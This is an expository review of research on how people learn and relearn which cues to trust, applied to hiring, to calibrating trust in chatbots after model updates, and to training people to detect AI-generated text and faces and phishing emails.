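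According to Holzworth's summary, the researchers suggest that information about cues helps more when the relationships are complex. The kind of outcome feedback probably mattered too. A student learns far more from a correct probability of 30% than from the fact that one patient survived. The 1992 result therefore shows that people can learn from precise answers case by case, but it doesn't show that they can learn as easily from ordinary outcomes.

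People can struggle to learn a rule from outcomes, even without noise, if they don't know what to look for. Adelman (1981) found that cognitive feedback led to higher achievement than outcome feedback even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, if the subject of the task gave no hint of how the cues worked.

### Where information about cues comes from

In these experiments, the researchers often knew the validities because they had chosen them. On Freelancer.com, someone had to compare letters with finished jobs, as Galdin and Silbert later did, before anyone could tell employers how valid tailoring was after ChatGPT's release. Cognitive feedback therefore still depends on outcomes, but it lets people learn from outcomes that others have collected. For example, a platform can combine results from thousands of employers who each make only one or two hires.

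Such information can also be out of date. Suppose a cue has a validity of .6 for 100 cases and 0 for the next 20. Its validity over all 120 cases will be about .5, which conceals the change. An estimate from the last 20 cases will be 0 on average, but its standard deviation will be about .23 because there are so few cases. Castellan gave some students figures for all the trials so far and others figures for only the latest 10 or 20, and suspected that the recent figures were less useful because they fluctuated more. After a change in validity, however, the figures for all the trials can be more misleading than the recent ones.

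Outcomes can also reveal a cue that nobody has measured, which a summary of known cues can't do. In experiments that Klayman published in 1988, 36 students learned to predict how a computer display would behave. Four to six cues controlled the display, including several that nobody had pointed out to the students. They used the outcomes to discover these cues, and did so more effectively when they could design their own tests. Discovering new cues matters because reweighting the old ones may recover only part of the loss, as in the three-cue example.

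### Missing, unclear and delayed outcomes

People seem to rely on a cue more after feedback stops, although the error-correction rule predicts that they will keep the same weights. In a 1971 experiment by Brehmer and Lindberg, 96 high-school students learned to predict an outcome from a single cue. When the feedback stopped, their predictions followed the cue more closely, and the same difference in the cue produced a larger difference in their predictions.

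Bauer found a similar increase that year, though it was statistically clear only when a week had passed since the learning session. People who also estimated how often each outcome followed each cue showed the opposite trend, with their predictions moving towards their estimates. So an employer who no longer hears how hires turn out may come to trust polish more than the evidence ever justified. Estimating how often polished applicants did good work might prevent this.

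Employers may also receive wrong feedback, such as a five-star rating that a client gave out of politeness. In Holzworth's summary of a 1973 experiment by Connolly and Miklausich, people performed worse as errors in the feedback increased, mainly because they became less consistent. Bonaiuto found the same year that ambiguous feedback seemed to prevent people from changing how they used the cues.

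Errors in feedback also make it harder to notice that a cue has failed. In the earlier example, an employer who initially saw a 1% chance that a cue's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 50% needed about 21 hires to raise that chance to 50%. If the employer misjudges the quality of the work in a random fifth of cases, the cue will have seemed only 68% accurate before the change (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2), while a useless cue still seems 50% accurate. The apparent drop is smaller, so the employer needs about 66 hires.

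Delayed feedback hurts learning more when people have to combine cues. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, had students sort rectangles of dots into two categories. Some heard a tone for right or wrong after each answer, and others heard the tones after every six answers. When only the rectangle's size mattered, accuracy in the last 100 trials was 85% with immediate feedback and 84% with delayed feedback. When size and dot density both mattered, the delay reduced accuracy from 82% to 71%.

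The second difference may understate the harm, because the researchers excluded people who had failed to learn. They excluded 8 of the 24 participants with two cues and delayed feedback, compared with 2 of the 20 with two cues and immediate feedback. The feedback also differed in order as well as timing. Participants with delayed feedback heard the tones for correct answers first, then those for wrong answers, so they could not tell which answers had been wrong. An employer who hears at the end of the year that four out of six hires worked out has the same problem, unless the employer can match each result to an application.

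People also have to pay attention to the feedback they get. Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback*, analysed eye movements from six category-learning datasets. Participants increasingly skipped the feedback as the task went on, though errors made them look at the item for longer. Skipping feedback saves time while a rule works, but could delay people in discovering that it has stopped working.

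### Learning only about the cases one accepts

An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. In 1978, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth cited this kind of selective feedback to explain why people stay confident in poor judgments. If most hires do well, the employer's selection method seems to work, even though the rejected applicants might have done just as well.

Suppose an employer hires only people with tailored letters, and the share who turn out to be able falls from 80% to 50%. The employer can't tell from these hires alone why the share fell. Tailoring may have become useless as a sign of ability, so that half of all applicants are able whatever kind of letter they send. Or tailoring may be as good a sign of ability as before, but the share of able people among all applicants has fallen from 50% to 20%. In that case, only 6% of applicants with generic letters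 are able, and the employer should keep preferring tailored letters.

Trying a few people who sent generic letters would help show whether tailoring still indicates ability. The chance that none of three such people is able is 83% if it does and about 13% if it doesn't.

An employer's decision can also affect the outcome. If the employer gives clearer instructions to people with polished letters, those people may do better work because of the instructions, which makes polish look valid. Björkman and Nilsson created an artificial version of this problem in 1982, in an experiment where the right answers depended on the participants' own predictions and not on the cue. Holzworth summarizes the experiment as an example of how people come to believe in a worthless cue.

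Selective feedback does not always impair judgment, however. *Constructivist Coding* reports that participants performed no worse after learning from selective and biased outcomes. They reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw. An employer might similarly remember a rejected applicant as someone who would have done poor work. This does little harm while the cue is valid, because the imagined outcomes resemble the real ones. After the cue fails, outcomes imagined from old beliefs would sustain those beliefs.

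Seeing the outcomes of options they rejected can help people notice when those options improve. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 525 people each made 100 choices between a certain 250 points and a gamble that paid either 500 points or nothing. For some, the chance of winning rose steadily from 1% to 100%, and for others it fell at the same rate. In both cases, the better option changed after the 50th choice. Some participants saw only the result of the option they chose, and others saw both results. The table shows how often they chose the better option in the last 50 choices.

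| Change in the gamble | Saw only the chosen result | Saw both results |
|---|---|---|
| It became better | 44% | 52% |
| It became worse | 67% | 64% |

People who had avoided a bad gamble were slow to notice that it had become a good one. Seeing the results of both options helped, but they still chose the gamble only about half the time, so lack of information was only part of the problem. Konstantinidis and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices and found that people who gave more weight to recent results adapted better, whether the gamble had improved or worsened. An employer who has stopped hiring people with generic letters may similarly be slow to notice that such letters have become good evidence of ability, even after hearing how those people did elsewhere.

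People who use chatbots choose which answers to check. At a learning rate of .1, removing nine tenths of a useless cue's weight takes 22 known outcomes. A user who checks one answer in twenty will need about 440 answers to collect that many. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the user will have accepted about 42 wrong ones without checking them. At a learning rate of .02, the same reduction will take about 2,280 answers.

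These figures assume that the user picks answers to check at random. Someone who checks only hesitant answers will never learn how often the confident ones are wrong. Checking hesitant answers catches more errors than checking at random as long as hesitation is a valid cue, but the user also needs to check some confident answers to find out whether it still is.

Studying only known errors is a poor way to learn which cues to trust. In Kamouri's 1987 experiments, people looked up records of managers' actions and the resulting orders from customers. Those who chose records by outcome learned less about which actions mattered than those who chose by action. People who saw the records in a fixed order did best. A user who reads only about chatbots' mistakes may notice that the wrong answers sounded confident, but can't tell whether the right ones sounded just as confident.

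### Is it enough to be told?

Telling people that a cue has lost its validity could spare them hundreds of checks, but they may keep relying on it. In Miller's 1971 experiment, knowing the true correlations did not protect most people from misleading labels on the cues. Even the clinicians, the second most accurate group overall, did worse with such labels. So a user who has heard that a confident tone does not predict whether an AI's answer is correct may still find confident answers more convincing.

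The comparison is imperfect because Miller's labels were false, and it was not unreasonable for a participant to trust a plausible label over an implausible number. Users who are told that a confident tone is uninformative have no false label to mislead them, only a lifetime of experience with human speakers.

Telling people about a reversed cue can help. Chasseigne, Mullet and Stewart (1997) found that older adults had particular trouble learning that a high value of a cue predicted a low outcome. In a second experiment, participants received an explicit description of how each cue related to the outcome. People aged 20 to 30 and 65 to 75 improved, but those aged 76 to 90 did not.

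People may also abandon good advice after a few errors. In two 1986 experiments, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave 268 students a rule that was right about 70% of the time. Some students were told that 70% was about as well as anyone could do, but they did as poorly as those encouraged to beat the rule. Students did better if they were warned that ignoring the rule would probably hurt their results, and worse if they could win money. The less successful groups changed strategy more often after wrong answers. People who had expertise, or thought they did, used the rule less and did worse as a result.

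In a 1970 experiment by Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher, 96 students tried to predict another person's judgments. According to Holzworth's summary, students who saw a regression analysis of the judgments learned to predict them quite accurately, while those who saw the person's own description did significantly worse. An expert's account of which cues to trust may therefore be less useful than an analysis of the expert's judgments.

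Information about cues thus gives people better starting weights but doesn't ensure that they use them. Outcomes let people check whether that information still applies. When outcomes are noisy, people also need to know how many errors to expect, so that they don't abandon a good rule after a few failures.

### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth later called environments "kind" if they give people accurate and plentiful feedback on cases like those they will judge. In "wicked" environments, the feedback is missing, late, distorted or unrepresentative. One of his examples is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing between examinations, and so infected many of the people whose illness seemed to confirm the predictions.

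Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied expert skill, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain stable relationships between cues and outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence does not show that either condition holds. The readers in Jakesch and colleagues' study may not have had stable cues to learn, which would explain why feedback did not help them.

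A technology shift can violate the first condition even where feedback is excellent. Experts may have learned a cue correctly over many years and still be wrong about it now. They then need new outcomes to learn from, and how easily they can get these depends on the task.

Programmers who use AI-written code can run it and see within seconds whether it works. Someone who tests 20 pieces of code a day will have 22 results early on the second day and 114 within a week. But the learning environment is kind only for what the tests measure. A security flaw may not show up for months, so the programmer can learn which features predict that code will run without learning which predict that it is safe.

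Factual answers are harder to classify because users decide how much feedback they get. Looking up a date or opening a cited source usually gives a clear result within minutes. The environment is fairly kind if a user checks a random sample and remembers what the answers looked like, but it is wicked in the same way as hiring if the user checks only when something seems wrong.

Advice about a career, an investment or a legal dispute is the hardest to judge. A person who follows a chatbot's advice to turn down a job will never find out how that job would have gone. Even if one piece of advice a month had a clear result, collecting 22 results would take almost two years, and by then the user would probably be asking a different model. The user can check the facts behind the advice, but correct facts can still lead to bad advice. To judge the advice itself, the user would need evidence from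 many people who received similar advice, including some who did not follow it.

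## How people learn the reliability of a particular AI system, and relearn it after an update

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day can judge an answer by the chatbot's record as well as by its wording. The record's validity as a cue depends on how well it predicts whether the next answer is correct. It is a weaker predictor when the next question is unlike earlier ones, or when the company has replaced the model.

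*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) explains three standards for trust in automated systems that John Lee and Katrina See proposed in 2004. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capabilities change. Specificity is how finely trust distinguishes one system or situation from another.

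Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about a contract the user pastes in, but only 65% of questions about the law that governs it. The user asks equally many of each and expects 80% of all answers to be right. This trust is calibrated on average but has no specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of question. The user will therefore probably check too many answers about the contract and too few about the law. If an update raises accuracy on the legal questions to 85%, the average rises to 90%. If the user's expectation rises only to 82%, the trust also has low resolution, because it changed much less than the chatbot's accuracy did.

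Trust can also be calibrated for a bad reason. A user may expect 90% of answers to be right because they are well written, and that figure may happen to be correct. But if an update makes the answers less accurate and the prose stays as good, the user's trust will not fall. Baltes and colleagues note that philosophers reserve the term "justified trust" for trust based on good evidence.

Knowing more about a system's reliability does not always change whether people follow its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

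### Generalizing from a few answers

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so users have to generalize from the answers they have seen. When judging people, it makes sense to consider how hard the question was. In the table below, the judge starts out thinking a performer is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees one failure.

| Who failed, and at what | Chance that a strong performer fails | Chance that a weak performer fails | Chance that the performer is strong, given the failure |
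|---|---|---|---|
| A person, on an easy question | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| A person, on a hard question | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| An AI whose errors are unrelated to human difficulty | 10% | 30% | 25% |

Someone who judges this AI as if it were a person will lose too much trust in it when it fails at an easy task and too little when it fails at a hard one.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems humans do. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 414 multiple-choice problems from international mathematics tests, and measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each problem wrong. ChatGPT was right 82% of the time, and human difficulty hardly predicted which problems it failed. But the 911 people who estimated its chances of answering correctly put them at about 90% on the problems easiest for humans and 65% on the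 hardest.

About 800 participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and revised their estimate for another, which was always hard. The regression results imply that a failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. But relying on how hard a problem is for humans is a mistake only if that difficulty doesn't predict a model's errors, and it may predict those of newer models.

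If people think of an AI as having one general ability, they may use it for everything or for nothing. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or to a random person, and saw the result of each choice. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best final choice was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI was named Morgan and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

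Choosing the AI for everything was a small mistake, which lowered scores by an average of 1.2 correct answers out of 20. It was also hard to avoid, because someone who gave 15 easy problems to the AI and 15 to people had about a one in six chance of seeing the AI do better by luck. Luck doesn't explain the difference between the two presentations, which also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people. But the black box led more people to the best choice only in the later sample of 117, after the researchers had labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level.

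Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a prepared answer. When the match fails, a parent who asks which car seat to buy may get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the second seems much stranger. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors of one kind or the other. Trust fell 75% more among those who saw the stranger errors. In that group, 39% then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors. Few people in either group went on to use it (1.3% and 3.3%, respectively).

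People generalize from only some of the answers they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A small language model trained on the responses predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

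When people do generalize from one question to another, similar wording can mislead them. For example, Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after a series of swaps, but failed a nearly identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are costly, because people expect too much of them. They scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs would match the models' results. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers had equal weight, but worst when the weights suited a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% confident. However, the eight scores in that case ranged only from .379 to .392. These scores imply a more striking problem, that people would be a little over 60% confident, on average, in every model's wrong answers.

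### How trust falls and recovers

If a user expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, a wrong answer is a much bigger surprise than a right one. Under the error-correction rule with a learning rate of .1, one wrong answer lowers the expectation to 81%, and it takes about six right answers to restore it. If the user expected 99%, recovery takes about 23 right answers. Trust would therefore fall faster than it recovers even if people had no special sensitivity to bad news.

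Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured the loss and recovery of trust with a betting game. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a made-up question with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and learned the result. After the tenth trial, some participants got several confidently wrong answers in a row. On the other trials, the AI's confidence was a good cue to whether its answer was right.

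| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to trial 40 | Average bet after trial 40 | Correct decisions up to trial 40 | Correct decisions after trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The 18,000 recorded trials imply only about 300 participants, so small differences between rows mean little. But bets clearly stayed low after five or more errors. Under the error-correction rule with the same learning rate, about 15 right answers after five wrong ones would bring the expectation back to 90%, but these participants had not recovered after 45 trials.

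Their decisions recovered better than their bets. The best possible accuracy was about 91% because of how the researchers generated the AI's confidence, and people who had seen five errors got close to that after trial 40. They seem to have relearned how to use the AI's confidence but remained reluctant to bet on it. This cost them money, since anyone who expects to be right 90% of the time earns most on average by always betting the maximum. Some caution was reasonable, though, because an AI that has misled its user five times without warning may do so again.

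Correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets much less than confidently wrong answers did, but they reduced earnings almost as much. Participants earned 4.2 cents per trial after five of these answers, 4.0 cents after five confidently wrong ones, and 5.2 cents if they had seen neither.

The loss of trust also spread from one topic to the other. When only the trivia answers or only the mathematics answers were confidently wrong, participants lowered their bets by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other.

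Early errors can be decisive if they make people stop using a system. If users try a chatbot three times and abandon it after any wrong answer, 27% will leave one that is right 90% of the time. With one that is right only 70% of the time, 34% will see three right answers and stay, probably trusting it too much.

Outside the laboratory, an error may not change trust if the user expected it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a 2025 survey, asked users how made-up answers had affected their trust. Of those users, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group learned that chatbots make things up only from the survey's own example. These answers are self-reported, and one participant described being more suspicious but using ChatGPT as much as before.

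Users may also trust an answer less after trying it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people through 182 conversations with language models over two weeks. Participants rated the answers immediately and again later, in some cases after running the code or cooking the recipe. When their trust changed, it usually fell. The evidence is thin because the study was so small and the p-value was .045 on one of at least four scales.

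### When an update moves the errors

An update that makes an AI system more accurate can make its user's decisions less accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor no longer checks its predictions for them.

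Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. They tested the effect of updates in a game where players and an AI called Marvin sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict from Marvin and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also pay for a guaranteed correct answer, which meant they earned nothing for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time and always wrong on one kind of object, such as blue squares. After 75 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

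Suppose a player has learned to accept everything except blue squares, which earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. An update then makes Marvin more accurate. If the update is compatible, Marvin might fail only on small blue squares. The old rule still earns 3.2 cents, and a player who learns the new one earns 3.4. If the errors move to red circles instead, a player who relearns still earns 3.4 cents, but one who keeps the old rule wrongly accepts 15% of all objects and needlessly pays for another 20%, which lowers the average to 0.2 cents.

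Players did better after a compatible update than with no update. After an incompatible update, they did worse until they had learned where the new errors were. The heavy penalty for mistakes made this loss especially large.

Bansal and colleagues also checked how compatible updates are when developers aim only for accuracy. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. Depending on the task and type of model, the new version was still right in 40% to 76% of the cases the old one had got right. Penalizing new errors during training made the updates more compatible, and the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly.

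### What users of language models do after an update

Marvin's players had simple objects to learn from and saw the result each time. Chatbot users often have neither advantage. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that they also typically have no record of what an update changed and no way to decline it.

People who know they are using a new model seem to start exploring again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analysed the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they worded things in much the same way each time. With GPT-4, their wording varied about as much as a typical beginner's. However, these people had chosen to switch and may have brought new kinds of tasks to the new model.

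When a company replaces a model without asking its users, they may experience the change as a loss. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,000 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They found a backlash when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and a recovery around GPT-5.1. They also cite Lai (2026), who analyzed some 1,500 posts from the "#Keep4o" campaign and traced the protest to people's dependence on GPT-4o for work and their attachment to it.

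Such reactions are weak evidence about perceived accuracy. DeepSeek R1 caused the sharpest fall in sentiment of any release in the Reddit data, with negative posts up by 16 percentage points, even though users praised its engineering. They complained about censorship and access, among other things. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found similarly mixed complaints in negative reviews of a chatbot app, from advertising to worse memory. The reviewers often judged a new version against an earlier one, so the old version's record still shaped what they expected. Measuring calibration or resolution would require comparing users' expectations with how often the models were right before and after the change, which neither study did.

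### Trusting a worse system and distrusting a better one

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues found that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it perform worse. Pareek and colleagues found that just telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures. A notice could also help users detect a decline sooner, since people who already suspect a change need fewer cases to recognize it.

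The opposite mistake is to keep avoiding a system that has improved. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model, someone who doesn't use an AI never sees it succeed, so even a very pessimistic belief about it can last indefinitely. If the technology keeps improving in the model, people who assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI adopt it too late, and then use it even for tasks that humans do better.

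How long each mistake lasts depends on how often people see the AI's results. Suppose a programmer uses an AI for a type of task only if they expect it to succeed at least 80% of the time, and updates that expectation by the error-correction rule with a learning rate of .1. If the programmer expects 95% and an update lowers the true success rate to 60%, the expectation falls below 80% after about 6 tasks. If the programmer expects 60% and an update raises the true rate to 95%, the expectation rises above 80% after about 8 tasks. But a programmer who avoids the AI and tries it on only one task in 20 will need about 160 tasks to see those 8 results.

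This comparison assumes that users can see failures. A tenant who asks a chatbot about the law may not discover a wrong answer for years, if ever, and can keep trusting a worse model for just as long.

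## Training people to use new cues

Relearning a cue by trial and error can take dozens or hundreds of cases with known outcomes. Training might shorten this. A trainer can give people a list of valid cues, let them practise on examples with immediate feedback, or teach them to check a claim against other sources instead of judging it by its appearance.

An early attempt to train people to spot AI-written text achieved little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people recruited online whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3. Each participant judged five texts of about 100 words. Untrained participants were right 50% of the time.

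Three further groups of 390 people received brief training first. One group read instructions saying that repetition and factual errors were useful cues, but that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Another judged three practice texts and saw the right answer with an explanation after each. The last group did the same with pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-3. Accuracy was 52% after the instructions, 55% after the single practice texts and 53% after the pairs. Only the group with single practice texts did clearly better than untrained people, and most of its gain came from the stories.

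The practice texts changed which cues people used. The share of their comments about a text's content rose from 25% to 50%, and comments about grammar and style became less common. But the new cues hardly improved their accuracy.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion?

Training can make people better at telling AI texts from human ones, or it can just make them more likely to answer "AI". To separate these effects, researchers report both the hit rate, which is the share of AI texts that people call AI, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of human texts that they call AI.

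Suppose a reader starts with a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The table compares the effects of training that only makes the reader more suspicious with those of training that improves discrimination.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy if 50% of texts are AI | Accuracy if 80% of texts are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 55% | 46% |
| More suspicion | 60% | 50% | 55% | 58% |
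| Better discrimination | 60% | 30% | 65% | 62% |

Suspicious readers catch more AI texts but also mistake more human texts for AI, and they are no more accurate overall when half the texts are human. When most of the test texts come from AI, though, suspicion alone raises their score by 12 percentage points. This matters for the JudgeGPT study because almost all its texts came from AI, and Loth and colleagues identified a group of "Skeptics" who gave every text low ratings.

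Clark and colleagues report how many GPT-3 texts participants identified and how often participants answered "human". Humans wrote half the texts, so the false-alarm rates can be calculated from these figures.

| Training | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% |
| Single practice texts | 50% | 39% |
| Pairs of practice texts | 50% | 45% |

Practice with pairs of texts and practice with single texts both raised the hit rate by about 14 points. Practice with pairs also raised the false-alarm rate by 10 points, so most of its effect was to make people more suspicious in general. Practice with single texts raised the false-alarm rate by only 4 points.

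### Teaching a list of cues

Several newer trials taught people to recognize AI-generated portraits. Untrained people are often worse than chance at this. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues found that people judged white AI faces to be human more often than they did real faces. In lens-model terms, people were probably using valid cues in the wrong direction. AI faces look more average and familiar and are less memorable, and people seem to take these features as signs of a real person.

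In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) spent about five minutes teaching people to look for flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. The training included ten practice faces with feedback. The test then used new faces from StyleGAN3, a generator released in 2021. Some participants were "super-recognizers", who do exceptionally well on tests of face recognition. The false-alarm rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average sensitivity and bias.

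| Participants | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | 46% |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | 51% |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 37% |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 36% |

Training made super-recognizers better at telling AI faces from real ones. Ordinary participants caught many more AI faces, but they also rejected slightly more real ones, and their ability to tell the two apart rose only from below chance to chance. In a second experiment, participants saw one real and one AI face side by side and had to pick the AI one, so extra suspicion could not help them. Ordinary participants were right 48% of the time with training and 42% without, and super-recognizers were right 64% of the time with training and 54% without.

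The trained and untrained groups were separate samples. Trained participants also spent almost twice as long on each single face, so some of the gain may have come from looking more carefully. Gray and colleagues did not test how long the gain lasted.

Training people to look for specific flaws helps only while those flaws are present. Gray and colleagues cite two earlier trials with passport photos that blended two people's faces. Training helped when the photos still had blurred hair and jawlines. It had no effect when other researchers removed those flaws and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin.

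Teaching cues can also increase suspicion. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 participants, a short training session made people 2.79 percentage points more accurate than a control group. They became better at recognizing AI faces but worse at recognizing real ones.

The best evidence for a cue list comes from DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute course described in the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). It covers cues that people take to mean the opposite of what they do, cues they overlook and cues they should ignore. Trainees learn that well-proportioned, familiar faces are more likely to be AI-generated, while memorable faces are more likely to be real. They also learn that very polished images are more likely to be AI-generated, and that smooth skin and smiles don't help distinguish the two.

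*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people. They told real faces from AI-generated ones less well than chance without a training course, and better than chance after it. A shortened version of the course still helped in a surprise test 20 days later. According to the University of Southampton, trained people correctly identified more AI faces and mistook fewer real faces for AI, so the course did more than make them suspicious. But computer models trained on the same cues were 94% accurate, better than the trainees, so people still left much of the information in those cues unused.

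These experiments show that the training transfers to new faces, but they did not test whether it transfers to other generators, because all the AI faces came from StyleGAN2.

Other cue lists have had less lasting effects. *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that tips in words or pictures helped people distinguish AI images from real ones without reducing their trust in the real ones, but part of the benefit faded over time.

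### Practice with immediate answers

People can also learn to detect AI text without anyone telling them the cues. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. A human had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4o the other, and both continued the same original text. Participants judged 20 pairs, including three attention checks, and a randomly assigned half were told the right answer after each pair.

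People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Their accuracy also rose during the session, from roughly 53% to 75% on the estimated trend, though results fluctuated a lot from pair to pair. Because every pair contained one text of each kind, this gain can't be due to extra suspicion.

People evidently assumed that the more readable text was the human one. This assumption was misleading, and feedback made them rely on it less. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when the participant found the human text easier to read. With feedback, they were 3.4 times higher.

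Feedback also made participants' confidence a better cue to their accuracy. Participants with and without feedback were equally confident on average. But those with feedback were most accurate when they felt most certain, while those without it were right less than half the time when they felt that way.

Feedback had not helped the participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study. They probably had weaker cues to learn from, and they could not compare two texts side by side. The Czech participants practised on many types of text but on only one model, and they were not tested again later.

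*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) tested training that combined a list of cues with learning from examples. The training drew people's attention to six qualities of a face, such as symmetry, memorability and expressiveness, but did not explain how to use them. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and their confidence began to match their accuracy. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation.

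The abstract reports that average accuracy nearly doubled, while the University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports an increase of "nearly 30 per cent" in under an hour. Both can be true if accuracy started well below chance and rose by almost 30 percentage points. Trained participants would then have been right about two thirds of the time on average, though a few were nearly perfect.

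These faces came from the StyleGAN family too. In the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training works for other AI faces and how to make its benefits last.

### What happened to phishing training

Organizations have spent much longer training people to recognize phishing emails, which try to trick someone into clicking a link or revealing a password. Security advice used to stress spelling mistakes and clumsy grammar, but scammers can now easily remove those cues with language models.

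Suppose 10% of the emails in an inbox are phishing, and errors appear in 40% of phishing emails and 5% of genuine ones. An email with errors then has a 47% chance of being phishing, and one without errors has a 7% chance. If language models reduce the share of phishing emails with errors to 4%, the chances become 8% with errors and 10% without. Someone who still treats errors as a sign of phishing will be more suspicious of the emails that are now slightly safer.

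Even without such a change, ordinary phishing training seems to achieve little. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Employees received a simulated phishing email each month. If they clicked the link, those in four training groups saw a lesson, while those in a control group saw only an error page.

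On average, the training groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Click rates varied far more with the choice of email, from 1.8% for a message about the recipient's Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. The trial counted only clicks on fake emails, so it can't show whether the small improvement came from people getting better at telling fake emails from genuine ones or from ignoring more emails of both kinds.

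One problem was selective feedback, because only employees who clicked received training. Fewer than 10% clicked in the first month, so the rest of the people in the training groups started the second month without having seen a lesson. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

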